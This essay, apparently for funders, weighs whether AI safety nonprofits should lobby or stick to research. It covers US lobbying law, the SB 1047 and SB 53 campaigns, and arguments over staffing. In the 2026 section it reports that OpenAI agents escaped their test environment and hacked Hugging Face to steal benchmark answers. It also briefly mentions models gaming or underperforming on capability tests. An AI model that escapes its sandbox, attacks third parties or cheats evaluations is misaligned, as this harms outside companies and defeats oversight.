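# Whether AI safety organizations should lobby directly or stick to research

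## What US law lets a nonprofit do

AI safety organizations are nonprofits that work to reduce the risk of severe harm from advanced AI. The field developed around research, but some groups now ask legislators to pass or reject particular bills. Funders and staff disagree about whether more groups should do this or stick to research and leave lobbying to others.

In the United States, whether an AI safety organization should lobby depends partly on its tax status and on a legal definition of lobbying that is narrower than most people expect. *AI safety advocacy*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, counts meetings with lawmakers, coalition-building, protests, boycotts, and attempts to change public opinion as advocacy. Only some of this is lobbying under the rules of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency.

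A research charity such as Redwood Research is a 501(c)(3) organization. Its donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. In exchange, it may lobby only within limits and must stay out of election campaigns. The Center for AI Safety is also a 501(c)(3), but it has a lobbying affiliate, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The affiliate is a 501(c)(4), or social welfare organization, which may lobby without limit but cannot offer its donors a deduction. The founders of Americans for Responsible Innovation set it up as a 501(c)(4) so that it could lobby.

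### What counts as lobbying

*Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*, a Treasury regulation in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations), defines direct lobbying as a communication that goes to a legislator or legislative staff, refers to specific legislation and reflects a view on it. For example, a charity is lobbying directly if its policy director meets a Senate aide and asks that the senator vote for the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bipartisan bill that would make developers of the most advanced models submit them for testing before release. This would be true even if nobody had yet introduced the bill, because "specific legislation" includes any particular proposal that the organization supports or opposes.

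Grassroots lobbying tries to influence legislation by appealing to the public. The message must again refer to specific legislation and reflect a view on it, and it must also encourage people to act. An email asking the charity's mailing list to call the Senate and ask for a yes vote would qualify. So would an email that included a petition to sign, or one that merely named the undecided senators.

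Much open persuasion is not grassroots lobbying because it includes no call to action. One of the regulation's examples is a newsletter article that praises a pending bill and recommends that the legislature enact it, but doesn't call on readers to do anything. However, paid mass-media advertising about a highly publicized bill in the two weeks before a vote is presumed to be grassroots lobbying, even without a call to action. In a ballot initiative, the voters are the legislature, so a billboard telling them how to vote is direct lobbying.

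"Nonpartisan analysis, study, or research" does not count as lobbying. Such a report may conclude that Congress should pass a bill, provided it sets out the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to form their own opinion. In an example in the eCFR, a study that finds a pesticide extremely harmful, endorses a Senate bill to ban it and names the undecided members of the committee stays within the exception. It would fall outside the exception if it also told readers to write to those members. A "fact sheet" that leaves out the contrary experiments does not qualify, even without such a request.

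A charity can also lose the exception through how it later uses a report. If it prepares a report mainly for a campaign and then mails it with a letter urging people to contact their legislators, the research costs of the previous six months may count as grassroots lobbying, along with the postage. A safety group whose papers might later be used in a campaign can avoid this by first sending them to universities and newspapers, on the scale usual for such reports. Then only the copying, the mailing and the letter count.

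Technical advice to a legislature is exempt as well, but only when it answers a written request from the legislature, a committee or a subdivision of either. A letter from one senator's aide asking for more information is not enough, though the reply may still qualify as nonpartisan research. A charity that volunteers testimony against a pending bill is engaging in direct lobbying.

Most work with executive agencies does not count as lobbying under tax law, because an agency is not a legislative body. A group may send an agency a complete set of proposed rules for carrying out a new statute without lobbying. This gives AI safety groups a lot of room to influence policy, since agencies write the export rules for advanced chips and many of the technical standards for testing models. A conversation with an official counts as lobbying only if the official helps draft legislation and the main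 purpose of the conversation is to influence the bill.

### How much a charity may lobby

The default rule for a 501(c)(3) is vague. Attempting to influence legislation cannot be a "substantial part" of its activities, and the IRS decides what is substantial by weighing all the facts, including the money spent and the hours worked by paid staff and volunteers. No percentage is decisive. Chung (2025), in *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, cites court decisions involving lobbying shares between 5% and 20% of spending, but courts have also considered how important lobbying is to the group's purpose and how continuously the group lobbies. A charity that exceeds the limit in a single year may lose its exemption and owe tax on all its income. It then also owes 5% of what it spent on lobbying, and managers who knowingly approved the spending may owe another 5%.

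Most charities, but not churches or private foundations, can replace this test with a numerical one by filing Form 5768 to make the 501(h) election. The election stays in force until the charity revokes it. The scale below for total lobbying comes from the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*. The U.S. Code sets the grassroots limit at a quarter of the total limit.

| Charity's yearly spending on its exempt purposes | Total lobbying allowed without tax | Most that may be grassroots |
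|---|---|---|
| Up to $500,000 | 20% of spending | 5% of spending |
| $500,000 to $1 million | $100,000 plus 15% of spending above $500,000 | $25,000 plus 3.75% of spending above $500,000 |
| $1 million to $1.5 million | $175,000 plus 10% of spending above $1 million | $43,750 plus 2.5% of spending above $1 million |
| $1.5 million to $17 million | $225,000 plus 5% of spending above $1.5 million | $56,250 plus 1.25% of spending above $1.5 million |
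| Above $17 million | $1 million | $250,000 |

A charity that spends $5 million a year may spend up to $400,000 on lobbying. This limit is the base of $225,000 plus $175,000, which is 5% of the $3.5 million it spends above $1.5 million. The charity could spend the whole $400,000 on direct lobbying, but no more than $100,000 on grassroots lobbying.

A charity that exceeds its lobbying limit pays a 25% tax on the excess, so a group with a $400,000 limit that spent $500,000 would owe $25,000. According to the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule C (Form 990)* (2025), it loses its exemption only if its average spending over four years passes 150% of either its total limit or its grassroots limit. For a group whose limit stays at $400,000, that means averaging more than $600,000 a year on all lobbying or $150,000 a year on grassroots lobbying. A group cannot raise its limit by splitting into several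 charities under the same control, because the IRS adds affiliated charities together and applies one limit to them all.

The election also benefits a charity by changing what counts as lobbying. The numerical test measures spending, so volunteers' time uses up none of the allowance, whereas the default test counts volunteer hours against the charity. The precise definitions described above apply only to charities that make the election. The IRS generally regards other charities as lobbying if they advocate the adoption or rejection of legislation, even without a call to action. Chung notes a court decision in which articles urging the public to react to general policy positions counted as lobbying although they mentioned no bill.

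Given all this, it is odd that so few charities elect. In 2012, the legal scholar Jill Manny estimated that under 2% of eligible charities did, a figure Chung repeats. The estimate is old and covers charities of every kind, so it is at most weak evidence about AI safety groups. Still, many research charities could lobby more than they do. Under the scale, one that spends $10 million a year and never takes a position on a bill leaves $650,000 of permitted lobbying unused.

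Small groups may spend up to a fifth of their budget on lobbying, but the permitted share shrinks as budgets grow. A research charity with a $50 million budget reaches the $1 million ceiling at 2% of its spending. To spend more, it must either risk being judged under the vaguer test or lobby through another legal entity.

### What a 501(c)(4) adds

Nonprofits that want to lobby heavily usually do so through a 501(c)(4). According to the IRS, such a group may make lobbying its primary activity if the legislation it seeks is germane to its programs. It may also campaign for or against candidates, as long as this is not its primary activity, though it may owe tax on the money it spends that way. A 501(c)(3) puts its tax exemption at risk if it does any campaigning. A charity that expects to lobby heavily should plan ahead, because if it loses its 501(c)(3) status through excessive lobbying,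 it cannot then qualify as a 501(c)(4).

Paired organizations like the Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund have their legal basis in a 1983 Supreme Court case, *Regan v. Taxation With Representation of Washington*. The IRS had refused charitable status to a group that planned to do substantial lobbying, and the group argued that this violated its freedom of speech. The Court ruled against the group, holding that Congress had only declined to subsidize its speech, not prevented it. As Chung recounts, the Court added that the group could lobby through a 501(c)(4) and collect tax-deductible donations for its other work through a separate 501(c)(3).

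The charity and its 501(c)(4) affiliate must keep their finances separate. If the charity gives the affiliate a grant to pay for lobbying, the grant counts as the charity's own lobbying. Salaries and a share of overhead for lobbying work count too. A policy analyst who works for both organizations needs to record the hours for each, and the 501(c)(4) needs to pay its share of the salary, rent and office costs with money that donors did not deduct. With good records, the calculation is simple. In an IRS example for groups that must report lobbying costs to dues-paying members, staff spend 3,000 of their 6,000 hours on lobbying, so half of the $300,000 in operating costs, or $150,000, counts as lobbying expense.

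A super PAC is a political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it acts independently of candidates. Unlike a 501(c)(4), it can work solely on elections. The Congressional Research Service's *501(c)(4)s and Campaign Activity* notes that political committees fall under federal disclosure requirements. A super PAC must therefore name its donors, while a 501(c)(4) can generally keep its donors' names from the public.

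### What the public can see

The public learns about federal lobbying mostly through the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a separate law with its own definitions. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), a lobbyist is a paid person who makes more than one lobbying contact and spends at least 20% of the time worked for a client on lobbying activities over any three-month period. Preparation counts toward the 20%, including research the person does with the intention that it be used in a lobbying contact. An organization that employs a lobbyist must register once its lobbying expenses exceed $16,000 in a quarter.

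Registered groups then file quarterly reports listing the client, its lobbyists, the general issue areas, the houses of Congress and federal agencies lobbied, and the amount of money involved. The spending figures look fairly dependable. GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), the yearly audit by Congress's watchdog agency, estimates that lobbyists could document their income or expenses for 94% of reports.

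Still, these reports give an incomplete comparison of safety groups and AI companies. The act is federal, so lobbying in Sacramento does not appear. It covers contacts with officials and the work behind those contacts, and a campaign that asks the public to phone Congress is not itself such a contact. The reports also omit most donors, because a registrant must identify an outside organization only if it puts more than $5,000 a quarter into the lobbying and helps to direct it. The act is broader than the tax rules in one way, because it covers attempts to influence the president, White House staff and senior agency appointees on regulations and other executive policy. A charity may therefore appear in the federal lobbying register for work that its tax return does not count as lobbying.

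### Who can afford to pay for it

Private foundations, the endowed charities through which many wealthy families give, face much stricter rules than the groups they fund. They cannot make the 501(h) election. According to an internal IRS manual (1999), any amount a foundation spends trying to influence legislation is taxable, whether or not it is "substantial."

A private foundation that makes a $1 million grant for lobbying owes a 20% tax, or $200,000, and a manager who knowingly agreed to the grant can personally owe up to $10,000. If the foundation doesn't correct the expenditure in time, it owes a further $1 million. A foundation may still give general support to a public charity that does some lobbying, as long as it doesn't earmark the money for lobbying. It may also fund the charitable work of a 501(c)(4), but it must monitor and report on how the recipient uses the grant. Many foundations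 would rather avoid these complications, which research grants don't involve.

Individual donors are free of these restrictions. What they give up by funding a 501(c)(4) is the deduction, and for a rich donor that is a sizeable sum. Consider someone with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a research charity in 2026. New rules, which the IRS (2026) sets out in its guide to tax withholding, disallow any deduction for gifts up to 0.5% of income. Here that is $25,000, which leaves $975,000 to deduct. The rules also trim the itemized deductions of people with very high incomes by 5.4%, so that a deduction that would have saved a donor in the top bracket 37 cents on the dollar saves about 35. The sum is then:

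- Tax saved: 35% of $975,000 = $341,250
- Cost of the gift to the donor: $1,000,000 − $341,250 = $658,750

After federal income tax, giving $658,750 to a 501(c)(4) for lobbying costs this donor the same as giving $1 million for research. Each dollar of lobbying therefore has to do about one and a half times as much good as a dollar of research to achieve the same total benefit. State income tax can push that ratio higher, and gifts of shares that have risen in value need a separate calculation.

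The tax disadvantage can disappear for smaller gifts. Someone with an income of $3 million who gives $15,000, and nothing else to charity that year, is exactly at the 0.5% floor and gets no deduction in 2026 wherever the money goes. The disadvantage may return, since donors might be able to claim the disallowed amount in a later year, according to the IRS's *Form 1040-ES Estimated Tax for Individuals* (2026).

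## SB 1047: a safety group sponsors a bill

In 2024 the Center for AI Safety Action Fund co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful AI models. The case is a useful test of direct lobbying because most of it is on record, from a senator's first request for help to the governor's veto and his signing of a weaker law, SB 53, a year later.

### How the group became a sponsor

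The idea for the bill came from Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. He had been going to "A.I. salons" in the city, where researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the technology's future, according to a New York Times report quoted in the blog Astral Codex Ten's account of the campaign. (The rest of that account relies mostly on anonymous supporters of the bill.) In mid-2023 Wiener released a bill of intent, which announces a subject before the detailed text exists, and looked for organizations to help him write the details.

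Nathan Calvin, then the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, said on a podcast in May 2024 that the Action Fund was created partly because policymakers, including Wiener, kept asking for help. He later told Pirate Wires, a technology publication critical of the bill, that it was created after Wiener had approached the group about co-sponsoring. The two accounts differ in detail, but in both, Wiener's request came before the Action Fund existed. Calvin also said on the podcast that 501(c)(3)s cannot do direct policy work. That overstates the limits on charities, though a long campaign for one bill might have used up the Center for AI Safety's lobbying allowance.

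A sponsor in California typically helps to draft a bill, finds experts, sends witnesses to hearings and organizes supporters. It cannot introduce, amend or vote on the bill. Such sponsorship is routine. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) notes, for example, that the state's labor federation sponsored SB 947, a 2026 law on automated firing and discipline. For SB 1047, the Action Fund gave technical advice and paid for a web page that urged visitors to contact their legislators, which is grassroots lobbying under tax law. Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center for AI Safety, testified for the bill on July 2.

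The Action Fund had two co-sponsors. Encode Justice was a youth group founded by teenagers to campaign on AI. Economic Security California Action, a progressive group, wanted the state to build CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers who could not afford their own. According to Astral Codex Ten, somebody made a deal to combine the groups' different wish lists in one bill.

Pirate Wires claimed that the Action Fund wrote the bill "in all but name." Calvin said that the sponsors advised, while Wiener and his staff made the final decisions about its contents. These claims are partly compatible, because a sponsor can draft much of a bill while the legislator decides what to keep. The inclusion of CalCompute suggests that the sponsors did influence the text. But the critics' version doesn't fit the later text well, because legislative committees and at least one AI company won large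 changes to it.

### From the first draft to the veto

According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), the version that senators considered in April 2024 applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and to models that could match their performance. Before training one, a developer had to determine whether it could rule out hazardous capabilities, such as making it much easier to build a biological weapon, and certify that determination under penalty of perjury to a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division. A developer that could not rule them out needed a written safety protocol and the means to shut the model down completely. It could not begin training if an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm remained.

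By June the bill covered only models that took more than $100 million of computing power to train, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). The committee's amendments made the bill tougher in one respect, by requiring outside audits from 2028.

In August the opponents won several changes. Legislators dropped the criminal penalties and the Frontier Model Division, and they replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a weaker duty of "reasonable care." They also restricted the attorney general's power to seek penalties before a model had caused harm or posed an imminent threat, a change Anthropic had wanted. Critics were not satisfied, and *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, published in From the New World, dismissed the end of the division as a renaming because a Board of Frontier Models survived. This is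 unfair, because the June text had both bodies, with the board supervising the division, and the amendment removed one of them.

The same article blamed the bill on billionaire donors who believed in human extinction. The Center for AI Safety did receive grants from Open Philanthropy, the large AI safety funder now called Coefficient Giving. Pirate Wires put those grants at about $10 million, but they supported the center as a whole and give little indication of what anyone spent on SB 1047.

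OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, along with the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups. The investment firms Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator each sent open letters signed by hundreds of startups. Nancy Pelosi also opposed it, and eight California members of Congress wrote to Newsom calling the bill's concerns "hypothetical," according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Elon Musk, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and more than 70 academic researchers, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, supported the bill. Anthropic concluded after the August changes that the bill was good on balance.

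The sponsors also claimed that 77% of California voters supported the bill. A more reliable poll, whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on, found 62% in favor and 25% opposed.

The Senate first passed the bill 32 to 1. The Assembly later passed a weaker version 49 to 15, and the Senate approved it 29 to 9, with more senators opposed than before. Although the concessions may have won over Anthropic, they did not persuade the legislators whom the industry was lobbying.

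Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also worried that it could curtail innovation. Wiener replied in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), a joint statement with the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. He complained that Newsom faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and that the governor's office had not offered this input while there was still time to change it.

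Astral Codex Ten doubts that these were the real reasons and points to Ron Conway, an investor and Newsom donor who apparently lobbied against the bill. The evidence for this is circumstantial. Wiener's complaint about timing, if accurate, is more instructive, and it is also a criticism of his own side. He and the sponsors had negotiated with committees and companies for months without learning what would satisfy Newsom, who could block the bill on his own. Overriding his veto would have taken 54 votes in the Assembly, five more than the bill had received.

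### The Gray Swan dispute

Hendrycks also co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells tools for testing and securing AI models. Gray Swan worked out of public view until July 2024, when it launched its first two products, Shade and Cygnet. Pirate Wires linked the company to his work on SB 1047. Hendrycks was one of the bill's chief advocates and had a stake in Gray Swan, and the bill required outside audits of large models, which would create demand for safety testing. Pirate Wires added that Hendrycks could gain power as well as money if regulators came to use Gray Swan's tools as the standard for judging whether a model was safe. The firm already had a contract with the UK government worth about £129,000.

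Hendrycks answered that the audits in the bill were the sort an accounting firm such as PwC performs. The auditor would check whether a developer had done what it said it would do, and would not judge whether the testing was good enough. He said that Gray Swan had no plan to offer such audits and that he, as an advisor, took no part in that kind of work. Pirate Wires was unconvinced, arguing that the auditor would still need test results and that a developer could buy Shade to produce them. It also pointed out that Gray Swan's website called Hendrycks "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor," and that the company could still decide to sell audits later.

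Hendrycks then gave up his equity. Astral Codex Ten, which values it at roughly $20 million, treats this as proof that he is incorruptible.

The bill's drafting history is evidence against the theory that Hendrycks designed it to create a market for his company. The spring version required developers to conduct audits "as appropriate" and had the new agency accredit outside certifiers, but it did not require developers to hire one. The Assembly committee's amendments in June added the requirement for an outside auditor's certificate. The sponsors could have asked the committee for the change, but Pirate Wires offers no evidence that they did.

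His description of the audits was only partly right, though. The June text called for a certificate of compliance, as he suggested, but to comply, a developer needed a protocol that identified tests "sufficient to provide reasonable assurance" against critical harm. An auditor would probably have had to form some view of whether the tests were good enough.

Hendrycks had a real conflict of interest, but there is no good evidence that it shaped the bill. He stood to gain from a law he was promoting, and Gray Swan launched only after he had testified. Giving up his equity removed the financial incentive, but by then opponents could already cite the conflict. If he had given it up before Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, they would have had little to cite. A safety group that plans to sponsor a bill should ask its leaders about such holdings at the start, and expect them to sell or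 to stay out of the campaign.

The bill's opponents had conflicts of interest too. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor, wrote an op-ed against SB 1047 that the congressional letter cited prominently. She had founded a billion-dollar AI startup with backing from Andreessen Horowitz, and according to a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, neither the op-ed nor the letter mentioned this. Requiring everyone in the debate to disclose such interests would have embarrassed the opponents at least as much as the sponsors.

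### SB 53, the bill that became law

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to propose a framework for regulating frontier models. In their final report, published in June 2025, they recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and government checks their claims. Wiener then expanded his existing bill, SB 53, to carry out the recommendations. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

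Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action also sponsored this bill, and the Secure AI Project, another AI safety group, replaced the Action Fund. Calvin stayed involved, having moved to Encode (the new name of Encode Justice). Anthropic supported the bill. OpenAI opposed it and, in its August 2025 *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation*, urged him to align California's rules with federal standards.

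The table below compares SB 1047 as it stood in June 2024, before the August concessions, with SB 53 in the month it passed. The details of SB 53 come from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

| | SB 1047 (June 2024) | SB 53 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those training models with over 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million | Those training models with over 10^26 operations; the fullest duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
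| Main duty | Take safeguards against critical harm, and do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of it | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it |
| Outside audits | Required from 2028 | Not required |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Reporting of safety incidents | Within 72 hours, including incidents that only raise the risk of critical harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; mostly for incidents that caused harm |
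| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's development cost excluding labor, and 30% for repeat violations | $1 million |

For a new model that cost $100 million in computing power, the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from at least $10 million to $1 million.

Legislators made many of the cuts to SB 53 late. An earlier version had a maximum penalty of $10 million and required independent audits from 2030. To meet opponents' concerns, legislators removed both and limited several reporting duties to incidents that actually did harm. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, which in the final bill cover only employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments weakened safeguards critics had sought.

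SB 53 was probably signed mainly because it was weaker than SB 1047. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group, had opposed SB 1047 outright, but they opposed SB 53 only "unless amended." The Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0, before Wiener added the main transparency rules. Right after the 2024 veto, Dean Ball, a policy writer whom Astral Codex Ten quotes, had suggested that supporters break SB 1047 into smaller pieces, such as transparency requirements and whistleblower protections. SB 53 looks much like what he suggested.

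The expert report mattered too, though perhaps more for its authority than for its ideas. SB 1047 had already included written safety protocols, incident reports, whistleblower protections and CalCompute. The report added the backing of experts Newsom himself had chosen, and it would have been awkward for him to veto a modest bill built on their recommendations. Astral Codex Ten, on the supporters' side, had mocked his promise of better regulation as a way of doing nothing, and it misjudged him.

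Still, it is hard to credit the report to research instead of lobbying. Newsom commissioned it because he had just vetoed a popular bill, which would not have existed without Wiener and his sponsors. Their lobbying seems to have forced Newsom to address AI regulation, though not in the way the sponsors wanted. Without it, there might have been no expert group to read and cite a safety group's papers. Nobody can test this, and Newsom might have acted anyway as the technology advanced. The companies had also already made voluntary safety commitments that a law could copy.

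### What happened to SB 53 in 2026

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and a gap in its reporting requirements became clear that summer. AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. At a hearing on August 10, an official of the governor's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The public learned of it because OpenAI chose to disclose it. San Francisco Public Press had warned of this gap in September 2025, contrasting California's rule with a New York bill that required reports even when serious harm was only a potential outcome.

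Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the hack. He has a fair case under the June 2024 text, which required developers to report any critical failure of their controls, or autonomous behavior that no user had requested. But the incident also had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of mass casualties or comparable harm, and OpenAI could have disputed that it did. Calvin made the more modest claim that the earlier bill would have let the state start setting up mandatory audits. Redwood Research and METR, another AI safety research group, investigated the hack on OpenAI's terms and agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked.

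On August 21, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted developers to monitor models still in training or evaluation for conduct that could breach another company's security. The legislature finished its session ten days later, and SB 53 appears not to have been amended that year. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, still listed better reporting of serious incidents among the things California needed to secure.

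Audits fared better. Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which WilmerHale says create a state-recognized framework for AI auditing with independent verification organizations. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, supported bills on independent safety assessments and standards for auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. OpenAI changed its position after a hack that embarrassed it, so although the sponsors of SB 1047 can claim to have been early, they can't claim to have persuaded the company.

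California has also sued OpenAI. According to the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the attorney general filed the suit on November 15 over the company's cybersecurity incidents, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

The threat to SB 53 comes mainly from Washington. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025, but an order cannot repeal a state's law. Musk's company xAI challenged a different California law, on training data disclosure, in court, and a district court refused to block it. Congress could override SB 53 and has considered doing so. A bipartisan House draft in June 2026 proposed to preempt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*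 (2026). A Senate draft in September would also have overridden state laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Neither has become law. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the midterm elections but thinks the new Congress could bring a federal standard.

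## Whether money and staff should move from research to lobbying

A few small groups ran the campaigns for SB 1047 and SB 53. Whether AI safety needs more of this work depends on what the same people and money would otherwise achieve, and for most of the field the alternative is research.

### The argument for more advocates

In spring 2025 Jason Green-Lowe, who ran a Washington lobbying group called the Center for AI Policy, argued that the field should have more advocates than researchers. He counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates working on US AI governance, meaning the laws, standards and company rules that steer AI development. That is about 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

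He got these numbers from the websites of the organizations he knew, with some help from LinkedIn, and sorted people by job title. He counted a "policy analyst" as a researcher and a "government relations associate" as an advocate. He classified managers and support staff by what their organization did. He left out government employees, most professors, people who recruit or raise money for the field, and technical AI safety researchers. He also left out the 22 staff of Epoch AI, which mostly studies trends in AI progress, and the ten people at his own group, whom he expected to lose their jobs soon.

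Green-Lowe argues that the value of support staff depends on how many people they support. On a building site with 1,000 workers, a full-time surveyor is worth the wage many times over, because good surveying makes everyone else a little more productive. On a site with two workers, it would be absurd for one of them to only survey. He thinks AI governance is close to the two-worker site. Passing a law changes AI companies' incentives. Lobbying for the law is one step removed from that, drafting it is two, and commenting on somebody else's draft is three. He puts most governance papers, which survey risks or sort policies into types, at four steps.

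With about 56 advocates, hiring one more adds 1.8% to the total. Hiring a researcher instead does as much good only if the research makes all 56 advocates 1.8% more effective. A researcher could easily achieve that by being the first to draft a workable law on AI audits, but probably not by being the two-hundredth to write about the risks of AI.

Green-Lowe had a stake in the answer because most of the field's institutional funders had turned his group down. He also kept his list of names private because some organizations avoid attention, so nobody can check his classifications without redoing the count. But his choices don't change the ratio of researchers to advocates much. Adding his own ten staff to the advocates lowers it to 3.1, and adding Epoch AI to the researchers instead raises it to 4.0. When he assumed that every researcher spends a tenth of the week on advocacy, at half a professional's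 effectiveness, the ratio was still almost three to one.

More importantly, Green-Lowe left technical researchers out of his count and said he had no complaint about technical research. So the count is no reason to move money from a technical group such as Redwood Research to a lobbying group.

The argument's weakest premise is that advocacy is the core task and research matters only through advocates. Some research reaches officials by other routes, as when Wiener based SB 53 on the report by Newsom's experts. Green-Lowe would answer that this is rare, and his own meetings give him some support. In December 2024 he met at least five congressional offices, including some on the Judiciary Committee, that were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers, which he could tell them without any new research.

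### The case for research

Lobbyists need something worth lobbying for, and the policy writer Anton Leicht doubts in *A Moving Target* that anyone yet knows what a comprehensive AI law should contain. His main example is the European Union's AI Act. Its drafters first aimed at finished products, then had to add rules for general-purpose models, including thresholds based on the computing power used in training. Developers then began to get better results by letting models compute for longer when answering, which made those thresholds a poor guide to what a model could do. Leicht says the threshold in SB 1047, which SB 53 kept, would have had the same problem.

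Leicht considers two ways around the problem. Lawmakers could pass rules that make sense whatever form AI takes, such as reporting requirements and whistleblower protections. He favors these but thinks they are too small for the problem. Lawmakers could also pass rules that take effect only once AI reaches a measured level of ability. He thinks the measurements are not good enough, since a developer could train a model to do well on the tests or have it underperform. He worries that a law passed too soon would "calcify misguided barriers" and waste political capital.

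California offers some evidence for the worry that rules become hard to change once passed. Legislators apparently didn't close the reporting gap in SB 53 in 2026, though they had little time to do so. Federal law may be even harder to fix. A former employee of the Center for AI Policy, who favors more lobbying, notes that Congress has historically repealed less than one law in full per two-year term, and suggests writing expiry dates into AI bills.

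Green-Lowe replied that basic checks would be better than none, even if they later went out of date. He estimated that the strict system his group wanted would cost the industry about $1 billion a year and the government $60 million. He gave it a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths and valued each life at $1 million, for an expected benefit of $1 trillion. That figure depends on the 0.1%, which he assumed, and a bad law could also raise the risk.

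His argument about how long legislation takes is more convincing. He estimated that even a bill with strong support in May 2025 would not produce working rules until about October 2027. California took about as long, two and a half years, to get from Wiener's bill of intent to a law in force. Waiting for better research before starting to lobby would add to that time.

Leicht has also warned that a failed bill can hurt later ones, because policymakers elsewhere may conclude that the case for it was weak. Green-Lowe answered that any serious bill will face opposition. Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together had 299 federal lobbyists in 2024. California's experience supports Green-Lowe on this point, since SB 53 became law a year after the governor vetoed SB 1047.

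The two men disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Leicht's uncertainty is a good argument against lobbying for a full licensing system, which the Center for AI Policy wanted, but a poor one against lobbying for incident reports or whistleblower protection, and he does not use it that way. He also gives lobbyists a reason to want more research, because a politician who takes up a frightening problem wants to campaign on a solution of matching size. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht more sharply criticizes attempts to organize a popular movement, which he expects to make the policy debate worse.

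Another argument for research is that companies may adopt good safety methods without a law. One reader argued to Green-Lowe that safe AI sells better than unsafe AI, so a safety method that costs little will spread. The reader added that inventing such a method may be a better bet than trying to out-lobby an industry with hundreds of billions of dollars. Green-Lowe agreed that companies would adopt most good technical ideas on their own, and objected only to governance research.

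In mid-2026 the head of CeSIA, a French think tank on AI safety, argued that political will had become the bottleneck, because companies do not use the methods they already have. SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management, gave its highest score, 35%, to Anthropic. A company that copied the best practice of every competitor would have scored 59%. But lobbying isn't the only remedy. CeSIA's head also complained that safety teams at different companies each have to rebuild the same filters against misuse, and he proposed a shared software library, which would be engineering work.

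CeSIA's head counted 40 members of Congress, about 7%, who had publicly discussed human-level AI or the loss of control over it, and only about three who had gone much further. The case for more lobbying also uses estimates from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to illustrate how much more political will might reduce the risk. Greenblatt first put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world carries on roughly as now and 7% under a strong international agreement, then raised the 7% estimate to about 19%. These are one researcher's guesses, and a few hundred more lobbyists would not guarantee an international agreement.

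CeSIA's head wants at least one advocate for every researcher, and perhaps three. That proposal relies on Green-Lowe's count, so it is not independent support for it, and CeSIA's head runs an advocacy organization. The evidence on persuasion may weaken both their cases. In a study of long doorstep conversations, which CeSIA's head regards as the most effective method known, ten minutes of talk shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. CeSIA's head concludes that policymakers need to hear the message many times, from different people, but the result could equally mean that lobbying does little. Hardly anyone has studied which arguments persuade officials on AI, and some of the researchers Green-Lowe would like to redeploy could usefully study that.

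Moving researchers into lobbying may not be the best way to staff a lobbying group. The skills overlap little, as Green-Lowe admits when he describes good advocates as extroverts who enjoy meeting strangers. A British lobbyist with five or six years' experience, replying to a 2026 appeal for donations to lobbying groups, reported seeing only one or two suitable openings in AI safety in the previous six to twelve months. One person's account is weak evidence, but it suggests that the field may be short of paid jobs rather than lobbyists.

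### Where the money goes

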